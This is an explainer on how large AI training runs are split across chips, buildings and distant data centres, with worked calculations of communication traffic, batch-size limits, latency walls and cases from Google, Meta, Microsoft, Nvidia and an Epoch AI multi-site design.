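A layer can't start without the output of the layer before it, and a training step can't start until the previous step has updated the parameters. Engineers can divide most of the remaining work among chips.

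### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies combine their gradients once per step. Avesani and colleagues give the example of a small model like GPT-2, with 128 million parameters and 12 layers, on eight GPUs. At two bytes per number, each GPU has 256 megabytes of gradients to combine with the others'.

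Larger models don't fit on one chip. A hundred billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, and training often needs four to ten times as much memory as the parameters alone. Pipeline parallelism therefore gives each chip a few consecutive layers. In the small example, each pair of neighboring chips exchanges 50 megabytes in each direction for every 32 passages of 1,024 tokens.

The last station has nothing to do until the first work reaches it. To shorten the wait, engineers cut the batch into micro-batches and send them down the line one after another. With p stations and k micro-batches,

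idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + k)

With eight stations and 16 micro-batches, the chips are idle 30 per cent of the time. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes a newer schedule that fills the gaps with calculations no other station is waiting for. With p stations, this schedule can remove the idle time completely if there are at least 2p − 1 micro-batches.

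Tensor parallelism splits the parameter tables inside each layer, so that several chips work on the same layer at once. The chips usually have to combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. For the same 32 passages, the 12-layer model needs 48 of these exchanges, each involving 50 megabytes.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks called experts. A small router sends each token to a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so the activations must travel to the chosen experts and back in every layer.

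| Method | What engineers divide | What the chips send | How often | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Gradients | Once per step | Longest links |
| Pipeline | Groups of layers | Activations and their gradients | Twice per micro-batch at each boundary | Building network |
| Tensor | Each layer's tables | Partial results | About four times per layer | Fastest links, in a server or rack |
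| Expert | Sub-networks in each layer | Activations | To the experts and back, in every layer | Fastest links, in a server or rack |

Large runs combine these methods. Training Falcon-180B used 64 copies of the model, each with eight pipeline stages of eight GPUs, for a total of 4,096 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, give formulas for the traffic in Meta's runs, some of which span several buildings. For a pipeline,

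bytes per message = 2 × (H ÷ TP) × (S ÷ CP) × m

H is the model's width, S is the length of a passage in tokens, and m is the number of passages in a micro-batch. TP is the number of chips that share each layer, and CP is the number that share each passage. Every micro-batch produces one such message for each group of layers.

For data parallelism, the traffic depends on the number of parameters:

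numbers per layer = (4H² + 3 × H × F) ÷ TP

F is the layer's inner width. In a mixture-of-experts model with E experts spread over EP chips, F becomes the inner width of one expert and the second term becomes 3 × H × F × E ÷ EP. The batch size does not appear in this formula, so if each copy of the model processes twice as much text per step, it does twice as much arithmetic for the same gradient traffic.

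### How chips add up their gradients

Combining gradients requires an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every participant with the sum of all contributions. In a common version, N chips form a ring and each cuts its gradient into N pieces. In each round, every chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 rounds, each chip holds one finished piece of the sum. Another N − 1 rounds pass the finished pieces around. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) gives the time as

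time = 2(N − 1) × latency + 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × message size ÷ bandwidth

The bandwidth part hardly changes as the ring grows. With four members, it is 1.5 times the message size divided by the bandwidth, and with more members it never exceeds 2 times. The latency part grows in proportion to the number of members, so it makes up more and more of the total, as *SHORTCUT* (2025) points out. If each message between servers takes 5 microseconds, latency adds 0.15 milliseconds for 16 members and 100 milliseconds for 10,000. Arranging the 10,000 members as a branching tree reduces the 100 milliseconds to about 0.14, because the number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of the number of members.

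Actual delays are often longer than 5 microseconds. Li and colleagues report that 99 per cent of messages inside one of Meta's buildings arrive within 40 microseconds. Light could travel 8 kilometres through fibre in that time, so most of the delay for the slowest messages must come from switches and queues rather than distance.

### A worked example

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, and the router in each layer chooses from 384 experts, each with an inner width of 3,072.

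Suppose an engineer trains a model of this shape on Nvidia racks of 72 GPUs. In each rack, 64 GPUs share the experts and eight are spares. Eight racks form a pipeline that holds one copy of the model, with seven or eight layers per rack. Sixteen copies use 8,192 GPUs in 128 racks, a little under a fifth of a building at Abilene. In each step, every GPU processes 16 passages of 4,096 tokens, one after another, so the whole batch has 67 million tokens. This layout is an illustration, and DeepSeek's own may differ.

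Each GPU's share of the arithmetic is

6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 67 × 10⁶ ÷ 8,192 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per GPU for an earlier DeepSeek model on GB200 chips. At that speed, the arithmetic takes 2.4 seconds.

Expert traffic is the largest. If the router picks six experts per token, as in the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each token's activations make six trips out and six back in the forward pass, and the same number in the backward pass. At 14 kilobytes per trip, that is 344 kilobytes per token per layer. Each GPU handles 65,536 tokens in seven or eight layers, so it sends about 170 gigabytes per step.

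Each pipeline message contains 2 × 7,168 × 4,096 bytes, or 59 megabytes. Sixteen go forward and 16 go back, for a total of 1.9 gigabytes. For the gradients, Li and colleagues' formula gives 600 million numbers per layer, or 9.2 gigabytes for all the layers on one GPU. In a ring of 16 copies, each GPU must send nearly twice that.

Links inside the rack carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction per GPU, according to *LatentMoE* (2026). The building network is assumed to carry 50 gigabytes per second, the rate for the H100 servers in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis.

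| Traffic | Sent by each GPU per step | Time on rack links | Time on building network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 170 GB | 0.19 s | 3.4 s |
| Pipeline | 1.9 GB | 0.002 s | 0.04 s |
| Gradients | 17 GB | 0.02 s | 0.34 s |

On the building network, the expert traffic would take longer than the arithmetic. Inside the rack it takes less than a tenth as long. The other traffic can use the slower network, especially because chips can send data while they calculate. For example, the last layer's gradients are ready to send while the backward pass is still computing those of earlier layers. Even at a latency of 40 microseconds per message, the ring's 30 rounds add only 1.2 milliseconds, which is negligible here.

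The engineer could use nearly the whole building by running 80 copies instead of 16, which would take 640 racks. Each step would then process five times as much text, 336 million tokens, in the same time, but the model would not learn five times as fast.

### Why larger batches stop helping

The gradient from a batch estimates the gradient for all text, just as an opinion poll estimates what a whole country thinks. A poll of 1,000 people is much more reliable than one of 10, but going from a million people to ten million hardly helps. Similarly, beyond a certain batch size, adding more text usually does little to change the optimizer's direction.

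Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Power Lines*. Their experiments covered about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They describe the amount of data needed to reach a given quality as

data = D_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

B is the batch size, D_min the least data that could be enough, and B_crit the critical batch size. Dividing by B gives the number of steps:

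steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B), where S_min = D_min ÷ B_crit

| Batch size | Data, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 11 | 1.1 |

Training takes at least S_min steps, however large the batch, and these steps have to run in sequence. They correspond to the sequential part of a program in Amdahl's law.

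Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data and not on the size of the model. It grows roughly as the square root of the data. With both quantities in tokens, their fitted law is

B_crit ≈ 96 × D_min^0.462

An older experiment supports the law. Google's language model BERT trained on 85 billion tokens, for which the law puts the critical batch size at 11 to 12 million tokens. Researchers cut BERT's training time from three days to 76 minutes by raising the batch size from 65,000 tokens to 4 million, but raising it from 8.4 million to 16.8 million did not make training any faster.

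Suppose the model in the worked example needs at least 24 trillion tokens. The law then gives a critical batch size of 147 million tokens and a minimum of about 163,000 steps. Training takes 521,000 steps and about 14 days with 16 copies. With 80 copies, it takes 235,000 steps and six and a half days, so five times as many chips make the run only 2.2 times faster. These figures are extrapolated, since none of Bergsma and colleagues' models trained on more than about 550 billion tokens.

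Longer runs can use larger batches, but they also need more sequential steps. Training on a hundred times as much data raises the critical batch size about eightfold and the minimum number of steps about twelvefold.

The minimum number of steps depends partly on the training method, and better optimizers may reduce it. Bergsma and colleagues used AdamW, the standard choice. According to *Turbo-Muon* (2025), a newer optimizer, Muon, has a larger critical batch size. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon with large batches gave better results than AdamW with smaller ones, as long as the batch started small and grew early in training. Of the five optimizers compared in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), SOAP did best with smaller batches and Shampoo with the largest tested.

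### The largest run that fits into three months

The engineer could also use more chips without enlarging the batch, by cutting each layer or passage into smaller pieces. Each chip then has less to calculate between exchanges. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the limits of this approach.

They fixed the run at three months, so a larger run needs more GPUs working at once. They assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a widely used rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also assumed that GPUs never fail and that experts always receive equal amounts of work, and they simplified the model to a stack of blocks with two matrix multiplications each. For simple estimates, they used 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens. In a fuller computer model, they let the number of blocks and the batch size grow with the run and searched for the best combination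 of the four kinds of parallelism.

Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger. It needs ten times as many tokens, so training takes a hundred times as much computation. To still finish in three months, the developer needs a hundred times as many GPUs. But if the batch stays the same size, each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each GPU does a tenth as much work per step as before.

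Smaller pieces of work need more communication relative to arithmetic. A matrix multiplication is like a block whose volume is the arithmetic and whose surface is the data that has to move. Halving every side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Once the pieces are small enough, the chips spend more time moving data than calculating.

Combining the methods delays that point. Network traffic from data and pipeline parallelism grows in proportion to the number of copies or stages, but traffic from tensor parallelism grows only as the square root of the number of pieces. If a very large machine gets 16 times as many GPUs, traffic is lowest with twice as many copies, twice as many stages and four times as many pieces per layer.

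Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that training on H100s in servers of eight stays efficient up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, counting a run as efficient if utilisation is at least 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. A run of that size would use 40 times as much compute as Grok 4's. It would take about six and a half million H100s three months, running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

The limit was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸. The H100 calculates much faster, but its memory and network links did not improve as much. The two researchers also calculated how the H100's limit would change under other assumptions, for models without experts:

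| Assumption | Efficient training ends at |
|---|---|
| Existing servers and network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All GPUs linked as fast as those in one server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Existing hardware, much faster growth in batch size | 3 × 10³³ |

The last row uses a batch-size rule that DeepSeek published in 2024, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered rather optimistic.

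### The latency wall

A developer willing to waste computing power can train beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by adding more GPUs, though each GPU will do less useful work. Delay sets a firmer limit on the size of a training run.

A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, which takes 20N ÷ B steps. Each step has to pass through L blocks forward and L blocks back, with two multiplications per block each way, so it contains 4L multiplications in sequence. If each takes at least t seconds,

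training time ≥ (20N ÷ B) × 4L × t

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set t at 9 microseconds. They had measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices, and network delays are also measured in microseconds. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and three months, or 7.8 million seconds,

N ≤ 4 × 10⁶ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ÷ (80 × 100 × 9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁴

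Training a model with N = 430 trillion parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or about 2 × 10³¹, FLOP. The run would take two billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each. More GPUs could not shorten these steps, so a larger run would not finish in time at any price.

The limit in FLOP is very sensitive to the assumptions because it grows as the square of (B × training time) ÷ (L × t). If t were three times as long, the limit would fall to a ninth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimate uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude.

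Distance could lower the limit too. If each of the 400 multiplications in a step also had to wait 10 microseconds for a signal to cross the Abilene site, t would rise from 9 to 19 microseconds and the limit would fall to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still 10,000 times larger than Grok 4's run. Engineers can avoid most of this loss by placing the chips that share a layer next to each other.

### What has changed since 2024

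The assumption about batch size now looks too cautious. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's full model allows a batch of about 27 million tokens. Such a run would use about 260 trillion tokens, for which Bergsma and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of 440 million tokens. Training with the full 440 million would take twice the minimum data, and so twice the computation, but a smaller increase in batch size would add much less.

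Epoch AI reran the calculation with a similar rule from a 2024 study by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, which defines the critical batch size as the one at which training needs only 20 per cent more data. This raised the limit of efficient training from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The groups of GPUs that share very fast links have also grown, from eight to 72. The benchmarks in *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) spread a model's experts over 64 GPUs in one rack, as in the worked example. With groups of eight, almost 90 per cent of the example's expert traffic would have to cross the building network, which would take about three seconds per step.

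From the H100 to the GB200, groups of GPUs joined by fast links grew to 72, but link speed within a group only doubled, while peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about two and a half times. The larger groups should therefore raise the limit on efficient training, but by less than the factor of 20 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found for fast links between all GPUs.

A single campus can now almost reach their original limit. At 30 per cent of its 8-bit peak, Colossus 2 could do about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, and a gigawatt of Rubin chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁸. If the newer estimates of critical batch size hold at this scale, communication inside the site should not stop the chips from training one model together efficiently. Adding chips to a run of fixed size would still speed it up less than proportionally.

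### How much of the peak training uses

Published utilisation figures depend heavily on how people calculate them. In the Megatron Core tests, each GB200 did 1.05 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) puts the chip's 16-bit peak at 2.5 × 10¹⁵, which makes the utilisation 42 per cent. But the tests used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, and measured against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, utilisation was 21 per cent. The corresponding figures for the H100 are 37 and 19 per cent. The benchmark software also forced every expert to receive the same number of tokens, which a real router does not guarantee.

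*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also divides its 8-bit results by the 16-bit peak, and warns that its speeds cannot be compared fairly with Megatron Core's because the chips, models and sizes of the linked groups differ.

A count of brains that starts from the 8-bit peak should therefore use the lower utilisation figure, 21 per cent. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, a gigawatt of Rubin chips then matches about a million brains instead of 1.5 million.

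## Training one model across buildings and cities in step

When a training run needs more chips than one site can hold, the simplest solution is to keep the same training method and connect several sites over a longer network. Each site processes its own share of the batch, all sites exchange gradients at every step, and the next step starts only when the exchange is complete. Apart from rounding, this produces the same model as training in one place, so distance affects only how long training takes.

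### What companies have run and what they have announced

Google has trained models in step across data centres since at least 2023. It trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model in its first Gemini series, on its own AI chips, called TPUs, in groups called superpods. According to the technical report *Gemini* (2023), the chips in each superpod split the model between them, while superpods in different data centres processed different data. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but did not say how many.

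*Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, describes a later run on several pods of 8,960 chips each, again in several data centres. The chips spent 93.4 per cent of the time computing. Recovery from hardware failures, which happened several times an hour, took up the rest. After most failures the run lost only tens of seconds, because it continued with fewer chips while the faulty group recovered. Waiting for healthy replacements would have taken ten minutes or more.

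*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure of 97 per cent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Google attributes the lost time to failures, so the drop probably reflects the number of chips more than the distance between them, although short waits for gradients may count as computing time.

Google has not published the distances. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 trained in two to four neighbouring buildings. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024) that Google's software could train one model in step across all the campuses of a region. The campuses around Omaha are about 25 to 80 kilometres apart.

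Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, announced that Google can now connect 134,000 TPUs in one data centre, and more than a million across several sites, as one training cluster. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, reported that the two halves of the 134,000-chip machine can exchange up to 47 petabits (47 million gigabits) per second. A separate network, Jupiter, links the sites for very large runs. Neither announcement names a model trained on a million chips.

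Meta has published the most detailed account of actual runs. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building. Li and colleagues report that its largest runs since Llama 4 have used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings.

Microsoft announced the most ambitious link in November 2025, when it said it had joined its new "Fairwater" data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 1,100 kilometres apart according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 190,000 kilometres of fibre, and quotes the manager Alistair Speirs on "a network of sites supporting that one job". The article doesn't name any model trained across both sites. It also quotes Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, who says developers will need to train across regions, but "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

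The two sites may not have been ready for such a run until recently. Microsoft announced only in June 2026 that it had finished the Wisconsin data centre, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has 636 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 769,000 H100s. A link between sites can also be used for jobs that need not run in step. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes assigning different jobs to different sites, such as training one model and producing artificial data for another.

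Smaller customers can now rent a linked cluster too. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two data centres 83 kilometres apart over 12 strands of dark fibre, which is cable that a network operator has laid but left unused. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a page by WhiteFiber's supplier WEKA, lists the link's bandwidth as 136 terabits (0.136 petabits) per second and its round-trip time as 0.9 milliseconds. Light in fibre needs 0.83 milliseconds for the trip, so the equipment adds very little delay.

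### How Meta divides a run among buildings

Each of Meta's buildings contains several zones of GPUs. Chips that share a layer, a long passage of text or a set of experts are in the same zone, because they exchange data constantly. Pipelines run between zones in the same building, and only data parallelism runs between buildings.

Data parallelism suits the longest links because chips can send most gradients while the backward pass is still running. Only the first layer's gradients, which are computed last, must be exchanged after the backward pass has finished.

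With this arrangement, 11.3 per cent of all traffic crosses between buildings. The links between buildings can carry only a third to an eighth of the data that the GPUs could send if they all sent to another building at once. Messages between buildings are also slower, with 99 per cent arriving within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 inside a building. Light travels about 9 kilometres through fibre in the extra 45 microseconds. Li and colleagues report high GPU utilisation in these runs but do not give a figure.

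Meta expects future training runs to need millions of GPUs, some of them more than 200 kilometres apart. To prepare, its engineers built a testbed from separate clusters of H100 GPUs and up to 500 kilometres of fibre wound on spools. They could reduce the bandwidth between clusters by switching off links. They ran some tests on a separate group of 64 GPUs and simulated machines with 100,000.

### Sending gradients or sending activations

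Earlier studies of training over long distances mostly recommended pipeline parallelism between sites and data parallelism within each site. Li and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the model.

A simple count of the traffic shows why. Suppose that two sites train a model together and that each adds up its own gradients before sending them. With data parallelism between the sites, each sends the other one complete gradient per step. With a pipeline that crosses the link once, the first site sends the activations for every token in the batch, and the second sends back an equally long list of gradients for those activations. At two bytes per number, the traffic in each direction is

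data parallelism: 2 × parameters

pipeline parallelism: 2 × tokens in the batch × width of the model

The table applies this to the 1.6-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the worked example of training inside one site. That model has a width of 7,168 and uses 49 billion parameters per token. For comparison, the first row shows a dense model with the same width and the same arithmetic per token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

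| Model | Tokens per batch | Data parallelism, each way | Pipeline, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 49 billion parameters | 67 million | 0.1 TB | 1 TB |
| Mixture of experts, 1.6 trillion parameters | 67 million | 3.2 TB | 1 TB |
| Mixture of experts, 1.6 trillion parameters | 336 million | 3.2 TB | 4.8 TB |

Adding experts gives a model more parameters, and so a longer gradient, but does not lengthen the list of numbers (activations) that each layer passes to the next. Data parallelism between sites therefore sends less data for a dense model, but a pipeline often sends less for a mixture-of-experts model. The larger batch in the last row reverses the result, because it adds activations without lengthening the gradient.

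Meta's test results are consistent with this. Its engineers reduced the bandwidth between clusters to a sixteenth of what the GPUs could use. A dense model with 17 billion parameters then trained 28 per cent faster with data parallelism between the clusters than with a pipeline, but a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts trained 49 per cent faster with the pipeline. When the engineers cut the dense model's batch from 176 passages to 88, the two methods became about equally fast, and with still smaller batches the pipeline was faster.

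Real pipelines often do worse than the table suggests because they cross the link many times. Meta's usual schedule gives each group of chips several separate groups of layers, so the activations go round the chips repeatedly. In a simulation of Meta's 100,000-GPU training run for a dense model, this schedule produced hundreds of crossings per step. With a quarter of the normal bandwidth between buildings, the pipeline layout was up to 6.6 per cent slower than data parallelism.

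WhiteFiber's link would have enough bandwidth for the example model. If it carries its 136 terabits (17 terabytes) per second in each direction, sending the 3.2 terabytes of gradients takes 0.19 seconds, or 8 per cent of the example's 2.4-second step. The chips could keep computing during much of the transfer.

### What a millisecond costs

Meta's engineers simulated raising the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, the travel times over 10 and 200 kilometres of fibre. The model was again dense, and the machine had 100,000 GPUs.

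| Link between buildings | Extra time per step, data parallelism | Extra time per step, pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| No packets lost | 7% | 10% |
| One packet in 5,000 lost | 30% | 93% |

A network divides messages into small pieces called packets. In the common method that the engineers simulated, a sender that learns of a missing packet resends it, along with everything it has sent since. The sender learns of the loss only after a full round trip, so it has more to resend on a longer link. Long links also lose more packets. Meta's loss rate between regions is more than 20 times the rate inside a building.

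Delay can also make it hard to use the available bandwidth. A sender has to keep track of data until the receiver confirms its arrival, and a network card has limited room for this. For one connection,

data per second ≤ data on the way ÷ delay

Li and colleagues give the example of a card that can track 2 megabytes per connection when packets take different routes. At a delay of 1 millisecond, the connection carries at most 16 gigabits per second, even if the fibre has capacity for more. Engineers can open more connections, or keep each stream of data on one route so that the card has less to track.

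In another simulation, Meta's engineers connected data-parallel groups of 1,024 GPUs in rings that passed through two buildings. Because the rings had so many members, delay took up most of each exchange. The simulated model needed 62 exchanges per step, and its training slowed sharply when the delay rose to 1 millisecond. Adding up the gradients inside each building first means that far fewer participants have to exchange data over the long link.

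Some of the slowdown also comes from layouts that engineers chose for shorter distances. Li and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best layout for a given network. On two clusters 10 kilometres apart, the 40-billion-parameter model trained 9 to 54 per cent faster with the program's layouts than with the settings that Meta's engineers had tuned by hand. For the simulated 100,000-GPU run, the gain was only 1 to 8 per cent, and it was smallest at 1 millisecond.

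### A test over a thousand kilometres

In 2025 Nvidia tested step-by-step synchronisation over a longer distance with Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters. Its engineers first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in a data centre in Chicago. They then used 1,536 GPUs there and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Training across the two sites ran at over 96 per cent of the original speed, and utilisation fell from 51 to 49 per cent.

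Each data centre first added up its own gradients, leaving each GPU with one piece of the local sum. The two sites then exchanged and added these pieces, and each site shared the results among its GPUs. The software cut the long-distance messages into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing.

A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds. Light can travel 1,000 kilometres of fibre and back in 10 milliseconds, so the real route was longer or equipment slowed the signal. The test is good evidence that a delay of this size need not hold up training, but Nvidia ran it on its own products, and its post doesn't give the link's bandwidth or the batch size. The machine was also small compared with one of 300,000 GPUs, which would be a hundred times larger, and a machine that computes faster has to exchange gradients more often.

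### Twenty-three sites on one ring

Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training system made up of smaller data centres, which would sit next to 23 existing gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites. They would use data parallelism, with each site processing a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power.

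The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token. Training it on 2,000 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4 took. At 30 per cent utilisation, the whole system could do this in 100 days and would match about 5.5 million brains, using Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

The first question is how often the sites have to exchange gradients. Extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues' experiments, Epoch AI sets the batch at the critical size, 1.1 billion tokens:

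2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion = 1.8 million steps

100 days ÷ 1.8 million = 4.8 seconds per step

Epoch AI wants the exchange to take no more than 5 per cent of that, or about 240 milliseconds. Even if no computing happened during the exchange, training would then take at most five days longer.

The exchange is an all-reduce in which partial sums travel in both directions around the ring. Signals take 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the journey takes 24 milliseconds, and the switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond in total. The whole trip takes a little over half the time that a typical cortical signal takes to cross a human brain.

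Sending the data takes much longer. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient has 1.15 petabits. Epoch AI assumes a bandwidth of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites:

time = 24 ms + 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 220 ms

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and 44 times that of WhiteFiber's link. But it is about an eighth of the capacity Google reports inside a single data centre. The GPU racks could supply it, since even the smallest of the 23 sites would have network connections totalling 44 petabits per second.

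One fibre pair can carry about 51 terabits per second, so the ring needs about 120 pairs. Epoch AI estimates that laying cable costs $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre itself $6,700. Over 4,800 kilometres, that comes to about $290 million. Switches for the 23 sites cost another $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than half a per cent of the $90 billion that the data centre buildings would cost, and the GPU racks would add $150 billion.

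The design depends on a network with very few errors. Epoch AI assumes that errors would force at most about one extra transmission per exchange, which adds a millisecond. If the long links lost packets at the rates in Meta's simulations, the delay would be much longer. Epoch AI also assumes that coordinating the chips inside each site is a solved problem. In a machine that runs in step, every chip waits for the slowest one. Patel and colleagues describe a run by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which a few chips gradually slowed down and cut the whole machine's utilisation from 40 per cent to 30.

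### Bandwidth runs out before distance does

Changing the length and bandwidth of Epoch AI's ring shows which limits the machine first. The last column assumes that the machine never sends data while it computes.

| Length of ring | Bandwidth, petabits per second | Travel | Sending | Total | Share of a 4.8-second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 km | 6 | 2 ms | 192 ms | 194 ms | 4% |
| 4,800 km | 6 | 24 ms | 192 ms | 216 ms | 4.5% |
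| 9,600 km | 6 | 48 ms | 192 ms | 240 ms | 5% |
| 40,000 km | 6 | 200 ms | 192 ms | 392 ms | 8% |
| 4,800 km | 12 | 24 ms | 96 ms | 120 ms | 2.5% |
| 4,800 km | 1 | 24 ms | 1,152 ms | 1,176 ms | 25% |
| 4,800 km | 0.136, as on WhiteFiber's link | 24 ms | 8,471 ms | 8,495 ms | 177% |

Moving the sites ten times closer together saves 22 milliseconds, while doubling the bandwidth saves 96. At 6 petabits per second, the signal's travel time matches the time needed to send the data only when the ring is about 38,000 kilometres long, nearly the circumference of the Earth. With 1 petabit per second, which Patel and colleagues considered realistic between regions in 2024, the run would take up to a quarter longer.

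Builders can add bandwidth fairly cheaply. Patel and colleagues point out that most of the cost of a land cable is for permits and digging, so a thousand fibre pairs cost only slightly more than two hundred. At Epoch AI's prices, doubling the bandwidth would raise the cost of the network from $410 million to about $560 million. Spending more can't make light travel faster in ordinary fibre, so Patel and colleagues expect delay to become the limit in the long run.

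How soon that happens depends on the length of a step. The share of each step that the sites spend sending gradients is

(16 × all parameters ÷ bandwidth) ÷ (6 × active parameters × tokens in the batch ÷ FLOP/s)

where the active parameters are those that the model uses for each token, and FLOP/s is the used throughput. For Epoch AI's design, this is 0.192 seconds divided by 4.8 seconds, or 4 per cent. A larger model does not change the share if the ratio of all parameters to active ones stays the same, because the gradient and the arithmetic grow together. A faster machine raises it. Ten gigawatts of Nvidia's newer Rubin racks would finish each step in about 2.3 seconds, so the same exchange would take up 9 per cent of a step. Getting back to 5 per cent would require just over 12 petabits per second.

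The formula also shows why Nvidia's result does not simply carry over to a frontier run. If a developer trained the same model with the same batch on a hundred times as many GPUs, each step would take a hundredth of the time, but the gradient would be the same size. The developer would need a much larger batch, much more bandwidth, or both.

Small batches also make distance matter. Suppose the 10-gigawatt machine with GB200 racks had to use batches of 67 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion. Each step would take 0.29 seconds, and the 24 milliseconds of travel would be 8 per cent of that time even with unlimited bandwidth. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on whether batches of a billion tokens work as well as the extrapolation suggests.

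Distance limits other ways of dividing the model much sooner. If the 23 sites shared every layer of a 100-layer model, with four exchanges per layer, signals would have to travel round the ring at least 400 times per step. That would take 9.6 seconds, twice the length of the step, even if the messages were empty. Data parallelism works over long distances because it needs only one round of exchanges per step.

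### Why companies still prefer large campuses

Epoch AI concluded that its design is feasible but expects companies to choose a single large campus when they can. Every long link is one more thing that can fail, and a spread-out machine needs more complicated software to schedule work and save its progress. The builder also has to find workers in many places and get permits in several states.

A campus also leaves more choice about how to train, because it can use any method that works across distant sites, as well as some that don't. If researchers find a better method that requires constant communication, the owner of 23 separate sites might be unable to use it. Developers now spend more of their computation on work that splits up easily, which weakens this advantage, but nobody knows whether that trend will last.

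Even Microsoft, which promotes its links between states, packs the chips inside each site as closely as it can. The company writes that "the speed of light is now a key bottleneck" in connecting those chips. Its Fairwater data centres have two storeys so that engineers can place racks above one another and use shorter cables. The cooling system allows about 140 kilowatts per rack.

The main argument for spreading out is that no single place may have enough electricity. Microsoft cites land and power as its reasons for building so far from Wisconsin. Epoch AI found at most about 800 megawatts of spare capacity at any one gas power station, less than a tenth of what Epoch's design needs. In 2025 it expected companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to link several sites when they needed more than ten gigawatts. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle are already somewhat larger than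 the single sites it expected, each with more than a gigawatt of computing equipment.

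## Training across continents with rare synchronisation

Sites that exchange gradients at every step can be in different cities, but a very large machine then needs links of several petabits per second. An ordinary connection between data centres carries a few gigabits per second, about a million times less. Over such a connection, each site has to train alone for many steps before merging its changes with the others'. The merged model differs from the one a single large machine would have produced and may be worse.

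### One round of DiLoCo

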